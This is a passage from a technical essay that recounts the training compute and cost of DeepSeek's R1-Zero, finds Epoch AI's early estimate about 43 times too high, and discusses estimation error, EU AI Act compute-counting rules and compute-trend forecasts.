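The paper equates R1-Zero's 10,400 steps with 1.6 passes through the training questions. At 32 questions per step, that implies 208,000 distinct questions, but the categories of reasoning questions in DeepSeek's data table add up to only 80,000. The simplest explanation is that R1-Zero trained on a larger collection than the one in the table. If the 80,000 and the 1.6 passes were both right for R1-Zero, the run would have had only 4,000 steps, and the recount would fall by a factor of 2.6.

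### More operations than the chips could perform

The reported chip-hours provide a test that doesn't depend on the number of answers. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16. At that speed, without a moment's pause, the chips could have performed

101,376 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

in the hours reported for R1-Zero. The January estimate would have required 169% of that. Even all 147,000 hours, including the data creation and R1's own training, allow only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate would still have required 117% of the peak.

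FP8 doubles the peak throughput, which would lower the required utilization for R1-Zero to about 85%. That is theoretically possible, but V3's pretraining reached only 17% of the FP8 peak in a much easier setting. DeepSeek's reported hours and the estimate therefore cannot both be right.

The recount implies that each chip ran at 39 TFLOP/s, or 3.9% of its BF16 peak, which is believable. The lower and upper totals above would give 1.7% and 5.7%. The same type of chip averaged 343 TFLOP/s in pretraining, nearly nine times as much.

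Waits for the longest answers help to explain the gap. Each of the 650 rounds, including its 16 updates, took about 18 minutes on average. Epoch AI puts the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If even one of the 8,192 answers in every round reached the limit, these waits would have taken up 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek's actual speed during training is unknown, and its software used the token-guessing module partly to finish the longest answers sooner. But such waits explain how 512 chips could be in use for over a week and do so little arithmetic. They are also a good reason to generate 8,192 answers at a time, because with a separate round for each update, the chips would have had to wait for a longest answer 10,400 times instead of 650.

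Epoch AI calculated that the reinforcement learning would cost as much as pretraining only if utilisation were around 5%, which it thought unrealistically low. The recount puts R1-Zero's utilisation at about 2.6% of the peak that Epoch used. The run still cost little because the model generated only a hundredth as many answers as Epoch had assumed.

Epoch AI later repeated the January estimate in *How far can reasoning models scale*, which attributes it to Ege Erdil and gives it as about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute. In March 2026, Denain and Wu, also of Epoch AI, didn't revisit R1, but they assumed much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. R1-Zero's 3.9% fits only the appendix's range. At 3.2%, the geometric mean of that range, the recount would come to 126,000 chip-hours, 24%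 more than DeepSeek reported. At 10%, the geometric mean of the main text's range, it would come to 40,000, less than half the reported figure.

Other estimates may have the same weakness. NVIDIA reported 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation. At R1-Zero's average speed, the same hours would yield 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. NVIDIA's software may well have been more efficient, so the true figure could be anywhere between these two estimates.

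### Why the dollar estimate came closer

Epoch AI converted its FLOP figure into dollars by assuming that the chips ran about as efficiently as in V3's pretraining. Both the FLOP figure and the assumed speed were too high, and the two errors partly cancelled because cost is proportional to compute divided by speed.

| R1-Zero | January estimate | Disclosure and recount | Estimate too high by a factor of |
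|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 43 |
| TFLOP/s per chip | 343 | 39 | 8.8 |
| H800 hours | 494,000 | 101,000 | 4.9 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $988,000 | $203,000 | 4.9 |

Epoch AI's best guess for the total cost of turning V3 into R1 was $1 million, 3.4 times DeepSeek's figure of $294,000. Epoch had considered doubling its estimate, in case R1's own reinforcement learning cost as much as R1-Zero's, but decided against it because the batch size was so uncertain. R1's training in fact took 40% as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's.

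Correcting only the number of answers would have made the dollar estimate worse. At pretraining speed, the recounted operations would take about 11,500 chip-hours and cost $23,000, a ninth of the cost DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero.

Epoch AI's second check on the $1 million estimate used the same number of answers, so it couldn't reveal the error. Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of 2 trillion generated tokens by the price DeepSeek charged customers for V3's output. The result was $2.2 million at the full price of $1.10 per million tokens, or about $600,000 at a discount, which seemed to support the estimate. With 32 billion tokens, the full price gives $35,000. That price is for a service that can start a new answer whenever one finishes, whereas R1-Zero's chips had to wait for the end of each round and also had to run the reference model and the updates.

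### Two shares of V3's pretraining

The size of the reinforcement learning stage relative to pretraining differs by a factor of almost nine depending on whether one counts chip-hours or operations.

| Compared with V3's pretraining | Share of chip-hours | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| All the stages DeepSeek lists | 5.5% | about 0.7% |

The FLOP share for all stages is a rougher estimate than the one for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's data for the second fine-tuning contains 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two to three passes through them take 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed of pretraining, this would have taken at most 2,300 of R1's 41,000 GPU hours. If the chips spent the rest on reinforcement learning at R1-Zero's speed, they performed another 5 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Creating the fine-tuning data adds less than 10^21 FLOP. All the stages together come to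 about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours as 3.75% of V3's "pre-training compute". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares 147,000 chip-hours with 2.8 million and concludes that about 5% of DeepSeek's overall compute went into post-training. Both percentages are correct as shares of chip-hours, but multiplying 3.75% by V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, nearly nine times the recount.

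Chip-hours are the better measure of what the stage cost DeepSeek, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. They are harder to compare across developers, because hours alone don't show which run performed the most operations. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from December 2025, took four weeks on 200 GPUs, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That is about 134,000 hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, which has slightly more active parameters. *The Art of Scaling* describes a single run of 100,000 hours, within a study that used over 400,000, on NVIDIA's newer and much faster GB200 chips.

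### Work outside the 147,000 hours

DeepSeek's table omits the experiments DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips before training R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives no hours for them. The table also omits a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero that the paper describes, which was trained from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family with almost the same settings.

The distilled models are a larger omission, at least in FLOP. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples for two to three passes. The six have about 132 billion parameters in total, all of them active, so the operation count is

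6 × 132 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 tokens ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP per pass,

or 7 to 10 × 10^21 altogether. This is half to three quarters of the recount for R1-Zero. At the speed of V3's pretraining, however, it would have taken only 5,500 to 8,300 chip-hours and cost at most $17,000, because fine-tuning on finished text involves no slow generation.

Training R1's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, took at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming both were the same size and every answer reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 examples. The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1, while InstructGPT's reward model was about a thirtieth the size of its policy. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the 147,000 hours include this training, but it would change the total by only about 2%.

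### Errors that multiplication exposes

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the cluster size as "64*8" chips, meaning 64 servers with eight chips each, or 512 chips. Some software treats the asterisk as formatting and deletes it, leaving "648". With 648 chips, 198 hours would come to 128,000 chip-hours and 80 hours to 52,000, and neither matches the table. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about R1's training time, which it gives as about four days, or roughly 80 hours. Four full days on 512 chips would be 96 hours and 49,000 chip-hours, so the 41,000 in the table must come from the 80 hours.

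A more consequential error attaches the full cost to one part of the work. CTV News carried a Reuters story that put R1's training cost at $294,000 and its training time at a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. But

512 × 80 × $2 = $81,920,

which is the $82,000 in DeepSeek's table for R1 alone. The other $212,000 paid for R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. A reader who took the story at its word would conclude that an H800 cost $7.18 an hour, or, at $2 an hour, that the cluster had more than 1,800 chips.

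The story also sets the $294,000 beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Jacobs, in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, likewise calls the sum far below estimates for American competitors. Both compare the last stages of R1's training with the training of whole models. Including V3's pretraining and its extension to longer texts raises R1's training cost to about $5.9 million at the same rental price. The $100 million figure is about 17 times this total, compared with about 340 times the $294,000.

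## How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI's January estimate for R1-Zero was 43 times too high, a much larger error than the margins estimators usually claim. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two to three for systems since 2012. For older systems, whose papers often omit hardware details, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one entry in ten, even if the grading is sound.

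| Grade | Margin either way | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 1 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^25 |

An estimate is Confident if the developer reports the compute or everything needed to calculate it. It usually stays Confident if only utilisation is missing, because Epoch AI's typical utilisation range for language models is narrow. A further unknown can lower the grade to Likely. MedBERT, for example, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used tensor cores, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Speculative estimates rely on plausible ranges for basic facts such as the hardware and the training time. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it comes from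 second-hand reports.

The grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and the least certain of the three determines it. A model with a precisely known compute figure can therefore have a low grade if its dataset size is unknown.

When an estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs, some errors cancel, so the combined margin is smaller than the product of the individual margins. If k inputs are independent and each has a 90% margin of a factor f, the margin of their product is about f^√k, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Two inputs with a margin of a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 2.7, and five give 4.7. An estimate for a language model's reinforcement learning easily has five inputs: updates, questions per update, answers per question, tokens per answer and operations per token. But the formula is only as reliable as the individual margins,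 and for R1-Zero the real number of questions per update was one thirty-second of Epoch AI's guess.

### Five systems estimated both ways

OpenAI published both an operation count and a chip-time estimate for five systems: AlexNet and VGG (image recognition), Seq2Seq (translation), DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) and a search for good network designs that trained 12,800 candidates. The table gives the published figures in petaflop/s-days, followed by figures recalculated from the inputs that OpenAI lists.

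| System | Published count | Published chip time | Count redone | Chip time redone | Utilisation implied by redone count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 46% |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Architecture search | 22 | 31 | 22 | 31 | 24% |

The published pairs of estimates agree within about 40%. Two of the estimates don't follow from their inputs. The Seq2Seq count is a third too low, and the VGG chip-time estimate is about a fifth too high. Correcting them brings the VGG pair closer together but moves the Seq2Seq pair further apart, and the largest gap is still about 40%.

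The last column gives a better idea of how wrong the chip-time method can be. OpenAI's usual guess of 33% is within a factor of two of the implied utilisation for all five systems. OpenAI assumed 50% for DeepSpeech2, but with 33% the estimate would have been 0.16, about half the count. A margin of error of a factor of two to three therefore seems reasonable for systems like these.

None of the five spent most of its compute on generating rollouts. The architecture search used reinforcement learning to propose designs, but nearly all its compute went into training the candidates on images, which is ordinary supervised learning. Reconstructed utilisation is much lower for systems that generate rollouts or alternate between playing and learning, at about 1% for DQN and 3.9% for R1-Zero. A guess of 33% would be some 30 times too high for DQN and eight times too high for R1-Zero.

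These five are also unusually well documented. A paper has to report the network, data, chips and training time before anyone can use both methods. OpenAI had much less information about a neural machine translation system, and started from a nine-day run on 96 GPUs. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so its compute should have been 10 to 100 times higher. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. That step alone leaves a range of about 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days, which exceeds the claimed margin even without any uncertainty about utilisation.

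### The largest sources of error

The systems in the earlier sections suggest a rough ranking. Each factor below comes from a single case, so the order is more reliable than the sizes.

| Source of error | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Leaving self-play and test games out of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run | 500 |
| Unreported batch sizes and lengths | Guessing how many answers R1-Zero wrote | 98 |
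| Utilisation | Assuming 33% for DQN on a K40 | 30 |
| Number format | Applying 40% utilisation to V3's FP8 peak instead of its BF16 peak | 2 |
| Omitted passes | Counting 8 FLOP per parameter per token for R1-Zero instead of 12 | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic | Rounding in OpenAI's count for DQN | 1.07 |

When estimates differ in scope, often neither is wrong. For example, the figures for training DQN on one game and on 49 games can both be right. Confidence grades don't prevent readers from mistaking an estimate's scope. Even an exact count of the compute for AlphaGo Zero's updates would mislead a reader who assumed it included the self-play games.

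Guessing a batch size is risky because almost no outside evidence narrows the range. A team can reasonably use 32 questions per update or 1,024, and nobody can tell which from the finished model. For R1-Zero, two smaller errors partly offset the overall error. The answers were about 1.5 times as long as Epoch AI assumed, and each token took about 1.5 times as many operations, which reduced the error from a factor of 98 to a factor of 43.

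Chip-time estimates for reinforcement learning are much more likely to be far too high than far too low, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. If an estimator assumes 33%, the true utilisation can be at most three times higher, but it can easily be ten or thirty times lower when the chips generate text or wait for a simulator. A margin of "a factor of three either way" therefore allows too little for overestimates.

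Mistaking the number format usually throws an estimate off by a fixed factor, such as two between FP8 and BF16. The ambiguous word "TPU" can cause a similar error, since it could mean a core or a board, which differ by a factor of eight in AlphaStar's case. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the formats in its database, and it was wrong for 4% of the 192 models in a validation set, but papers that never mention the format are a much bigger problem.

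Leaving a forward pass out of an estimate usually makes little difference, because learning from an example takes as much compute as three forward passes. The error is much larger when the system repeats the pass many times, as AlphaGo Zero did with 1,600 evaluations per move. An outside estimate for InstructGPT was also several times too low because it left out the eight pretraining examples processed for each answer.

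Arithmetic errors come last only because most are small. In principle they can be any size, and Epoch AI made a 700-fold error in a worked example with a convolutional layer. A reader who has the inputs can find such an error with a calculator, but can't find a wrong guess about batch size that way.

### Checks that share an assumption

Suppose someone guesses that a model generated A answers of T tokens each, then multiplies A × T by the operations per token to estimate FLOP and by the price per token to estimate dollars. If A is 100 times too high, both estimates are 100 times too high and still agree. Comparing them therefore can't test A or T, only whether the operations per token are consistent with the price per token.

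Epoch AI's second estimate for R1 and the count of TPUs for AlphaGo Zero each share an input with the estimate they are used to check. V3's operation count and chip-hours may share an input too, if DeepSeek calculated the hours from the number of tokens. A useful check needs at least one input that the first estimate didn't use, such as the reported chip-hours for R1-Zero.

Two errors can also cancel. Epoch AI counts 210 million parameters in the transformer from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design, which it says matches the paper's 213 million. But the calculation gives the attention layers an input of 64 numbers per token instead of 1,024, and so misses about 53 million parameters. It also counts three vocabulary tables where the network shares one, which adds about 61 million. These errors nearly cancel in the parameter count but not in the compute estimate,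 because looking up a token takes no arithmetic and so the extra tables don't make up for the missing attention parameters. Correcting the input size raises the training estimate from 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP to about 9.3 × 10^18. OpenAI's figure for the same model is equivalent to 7.7 × 10^18, 10% above Epoch AI's original estimate, so comparing the two wouldn't have exposed the mistake either.

Erben and colleagues list several ways a regulator could verify a developer's declared compute, including checking whether the two methods agree. This check would catch careless errors, but not a developer who understated the tokens and the hours together. Records from the chips' owner would be harder to adjust, and they suggest that compute providers might be able to check usage without seeing proprietary information.

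In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. R1-Zero is therefore one of very few cases in which anyone can measure the error of an outside estimate, and we can't tell from one case whether an error of a factor of 43 is typical.

### How database conventions shape the record

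Epoch AI includes the base model in a system's total and lists fine-tuning separately, so a large error in the reinforcement learning figure can barely change the total. V3's pretraining and all of R1's later stages come to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the January estimate for R1-Zero would raise that by 18%, to 3.9 × 10^24. The total could therefore deserve the grade Confident even if the reinforcement learning figure were wrong by a factor of 43.

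The division between the two columns depends partly on the developers' wording. Epoch AI treats training as fine-tuning if the developers call it that or clearly use a pretrained model in a distinct phase. InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days fit this definition, although about 51 of them went into predicting ordinary text. The total of the fine-tuning column is therefore not the compute used for reinforcement learning.

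Some analyses exclude fine-tuned models. Epoch AI excluded them from its study of 63 leading models because they are less informative about the growth of pretraining. That is sensible for a study of pretraining, but it leaves out systems like R1, however much reinforcement learning they received.

Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for number format. It counts an FP8 operation in V3 the same as an FP32 operation in an older network, although an H100's peak speed is about 30 times higher in FP8 than in FP32. Part of the growth in recorded compute has therefore come from using lower-precision operations, which run faster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends the same treatment, on the grounds that a model's abilities depend mainly on the number of operations.

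The Frontier Model Forum describes the chip-time method more loosely, as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. For V3 at its FP8 peak, that would give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the operation count. This may be good enough for a first screening, but it would wrongly put V3 above a legal threshold.

### Counting compute under EU law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds for training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding,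 but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute fall on both sides of 10^23 FLOP, but this has no legal consequence. In an example from the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games is out of scope because it can do nothing else.

The annex on counting does not name reinforcement learning, so RL compute has to be counted under its general rules. For the 10^25 threshold, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts fit this rule, including those the policy learns nothing from. The table applies the annex to the kinds of work described in earlier sections.

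| Work | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | Yes |
| Updating the policy | Yes |
| Generating rollouts, even discarded ones | Yes, if they aren't public |
| Running a reference or reward model on rollouts | Not stated |
| Training a reward model or critic | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
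| Tests that serve only to measure the model | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The compute used to generate rejected answers counts toward a model's total, because a developer has to generate them to find the good ones. The total excludes failed experiments because they improve a model only through what people learn from them.

It is unclear whether R1's training compute should include the compute used to train R1-Zero, which generated examples for R1's training but passed on no parameters. A developer could call R1-Zero a teacher model and leave out its training compute, or include that compute because it contributed to R1's abilities. Test games like AlphaGo Zero's would raise a similar question for a model that the law covered. AlphaGo Zero's games evaluated each new network, but their results also determined which network generated the next training data.

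R1's total stays near 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on any reading of the rules, a third of the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of reading makes no practical difference for R1. It could decide which rules apply to a model close to that threshold with a large reinforcement learning stage.

Developers may use either estimation method, but they should document their assumptions, and the result should, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. That is much stricter than Epoch AI's best grade, which is reasonable because developers know their own batch sizes and utilisation. If an outsider's estimate is off by a factor of three, even V3 could be close to the threshold. Counts of regulated models are uncertain for the same reason. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. The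 true number depends on how many models near the threshold have been placed on the wrong side of it.

The annex contains two technical problems that matter more for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. One is its definition of the "large" models for which it allows the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. A footnote defines them as models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, whereas Kaplan and colleagues applied that condition to the model's width. The footnote's test excludes practically nothing. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would pass it with a context of a billion tokens. Yet at that model's width of 4,096, the attention computation that the formula omits already exceeds the 30% margin at about 15,000 tokens, and R1-Zero could write answers more than four times that long.

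The other problem is a general formula that multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a "full pass" (a forward and a backward pass). This works when every forward pass has a backward pass. Applied literally to AlphaGo Zero, whose self-play uses only forward passes, the formula would almost triple the total.

Under a separate rule, the European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If another company had made R1 from V3, the modification would have taken about 0.7% of V3's training compute. The January estimate implied 18%, which is also below the threshold, so the 43-fold error would not have changed whether that company counted as a provider.

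The European Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary, but there is no clear sign of a revision yet. Its website dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July 2026, gives two different dates in 2026. This looks like a mistake, because the summary reports the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no new counting rules.

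Pressure for change has centred on the thresholds, not on how compute is counted. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Act's scientific panel met in November to plan its first work. The topics listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not how to count compute.

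## What forecasters have inferred from the figures

Forecasters have used compute estimates to project how fast the largest training runs will grow, and to judge how far developers could scale up reinforcement learning before it used as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold error in an estimate would reverse some of their conclusions but barely change others.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years. AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of the systems OpenAI charted, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. That is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each, roughly the time between the two systems.

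If AlphaGo Zero used half as much compute as OpenAI estimated, compute doubled every 3.6 months over the same 62 months, for a total of 17.2 doublings. If it used twice as much as estimated, compute doubled every 3.2 months, for a total of 19.2.

A line between two points depends heavily on both, so the last column below is based on a line fitted to AlphaGo Zero and the 11 other systems in OpenAI's main calculations, each dated by the month it became public. All the doubling times are reconstructions.

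| AlphaGo Zero's compute | Line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, months | Line fitted to 12 systems, months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figure | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Half of it | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Twice as much | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Updates only, without self-play | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Removed | 3.6 (ends at Google's translation system) | 3.7 (11 systems) |

Without AlphaGo Zero, the largest run is Google's neural machine translation system of September 2016. Its compute was somewhere from about 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days. The low figure gives a doubling time of 4.1 months, and the high figure gives 3.2 months.

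The finding that growth had sped up is very secure, because OpenAI's ratio of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to AlexNet's would have to be 50,000 times too high to fit a two-year doubling time. Forecasts are less reliable, because extrapolating the trend five years ahead repeats any error in it. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 440,000 with a doubling time of 3.2 months, 100,000 with 3.6 months, and only 1,000 with six months.

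### Carey's milestones

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long such growth could last. Carey put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days and guessed that it had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. If the growth continued, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even after allowing for cheaper chips. It would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five to six years. Much cheaper specialised hardware might extend the growth by another three or four years.

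Carey then compared the trend with three milestones for human-level AI:

| Milestone | What it simulates | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | A brain running for 18 years | 7 million (range 200 to 7 × 10^13) |
| AlphaGo Zero's games | A brain playing Go for about 285 years | About 100 million |
| Evolution | Nervous systems over a billion years | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 |

The childhood milestone is based on the idea that a system with as much compute as a brain, similar data and an equally efficient way of learning should learn to do what an 18-year-old can. One objection is that AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake AlphaGo Lee, which is 285 years of play at an hour per game. Carey therefore added a milestone for that much experience, which the trend would reach 14 months after the childhood milestone.

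Carey guessed that human-level AI would be easier to reach than the evolution milestone suggests, since human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm. It might come after the AlphaGo Zero milestone, because general intelligence probably takes more examples to learn than Go, or before it, because developers could draw on human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero started with none, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games first, needed about a tenth as many games. Simulating a brain may also use more compute than reproducing its function requires.

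The estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute has little effect on these dates. Doubling it brings each milestone forward by 3.5 months at the growth rate Carey used, and counting only the compute for its updates delays each one by 28 months. Estimates of the brain's computing needs, by contrast, range over more than 11 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 11 years of growth. The number of games comes from DeepMind's paper and doesn't depend on a compute estimate.

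### Slower growth after 2018

Carey expected the trend to pass the median childhood estimate within 3.5 years, but by 2021 the largest runs had fallen far behind the trend. A forum post from that year, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. The post estimated that a run on the trend line would need around 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Its count of doublings implies a larger gap, of at least 500 times.

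Growth stopped long before it reached Carey's spending limits. The post put GPT-3's cost at $5 million to $12 million, about what Carey had guessed for AlphaGo Zero. Carey had warned that the limits were upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner.

How much the growth in record compute slowed depends on whether AlphaGo Zero's self-play is counted. With self-play included, GPT-3 took about as much compute as the reconstructed total for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, so the record hardly rose between October 2017 and May 2020. Without self-play, GPT-3 took 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is a doubling every 3.5 months and almost exactly on trend. But AlphaGo Zero would then never have held the record, and the earlier record to compare with GPT-3 would be Google's translation system. Between those two systems, compute doubled about every eight months, still much slower than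 before.

A commenter on the post pointed out that an early estimate of AlphaStar's compute, which was about 50 times too high, had also briefly made growth appear roughly on trend. An error in one system's estimate can determine whether that system appears to fit a five-year trend, even though it hardly changes the trend line itself.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 systems, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's study, and found that compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010. It also tentatively identified a separate group of very large models from 2015–16 onwards, whose compute doubled about every ten months. Changing the definition of "very large" made little difference. On this evidence, forecasts based on OpenAI's rate had assumed that compute was growing about twice as fast as it was.

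Epoch AI often assumed 10% utilisation where OpenAI assumed 33%, which could make individual estimates differ by a factor of three. However, an error that affects every system equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The choice of systems affects the slope more. The same article reports that compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which would mean a doubling every 4.4 months. The fitted line gives a slower rate because it uses all the systems instead of comparing a small early one with the largest recent one.

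Growth has been fast again since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates it at five times per year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is four to six times per year, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months.

Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have reached 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by that month, about 50,000 times more. An error of a factor of two in the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute would explain almost none of this gap.

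Grok 4's total compute is equivalent to 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, just short of Carey's median for a human childhood (6.6 million before rounding). The largest runs therefore took about seven years to approach that median, instead of 3.5. If their compute grows fivefold each year, they would reach the AlphaGo Zero milestone in about 2027. Neither date is much evidence about human-level AI unless the systems also learn as efficiently as Carey's comparison assumes.

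### How much room R1 seemed to leave

In early 2025, forecasters compared spending on reinforcement learning with spending on pretraining. R1's reinforcement learning appeared to have cost about $1 million, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* concluded that much better results should come soon, because developers could increase their reinforcement learning budgets by several orders of magnitude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument that January: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains."

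The same reasoning implies that growth in reinforcement learning compute will slow. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. Once it matches pretraining, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger total budget. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI estimated that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI then estimated was growing about fourfold per year.

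The tenfold pace came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, released four months apart. OpenAI showed a graph on which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, but its presenters didn't explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI inferred that it measured only reinforcement learning compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% on a hard mathematics competition with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. A model with so little training in total would be unlikely to score that high.

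R1's compute as a share of pretraining compute can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects the estimate of how much room for growth was left. The table uses R1-Zero, the largest part of the work, and assumes compute grows tenfold every four months.

| Share of V3's pretraining | Growth needed to match it | Time needed | Effect of the next tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
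| 18% of FLOP (January 2025 estimate) | 5 times | 3 months | 2.4 times as much |
| 3.8% of chip-hours | 26 times | 6 months | 33% more |
| 0.4% of FLOP (recount) | 240 times | 9 months | 4% more |

Reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining earlier in chip-hours, which determine the cost, than in FLOP. Given the utilisation ranges in Denain and Wu's appendix, a developer that used equal chip-hours for both would perform only about a seventh as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A forecaster who expected the slowdown only once the two used equal FLOP would therefore predict it too late.

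Epoch AI forecast when reinforcement learning would reach the scale of the largest runs, above 10^26 FLOP, rather than that of V3. Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, this would take about nine months. Starting from the recounted figure of 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, it would take about 15 months. The 43-fold error moved the date by only a little more than half a year because Epoch AI assumed such fast growth. If compute grew fourfold per year, the same error would move the date by 2.7 years.

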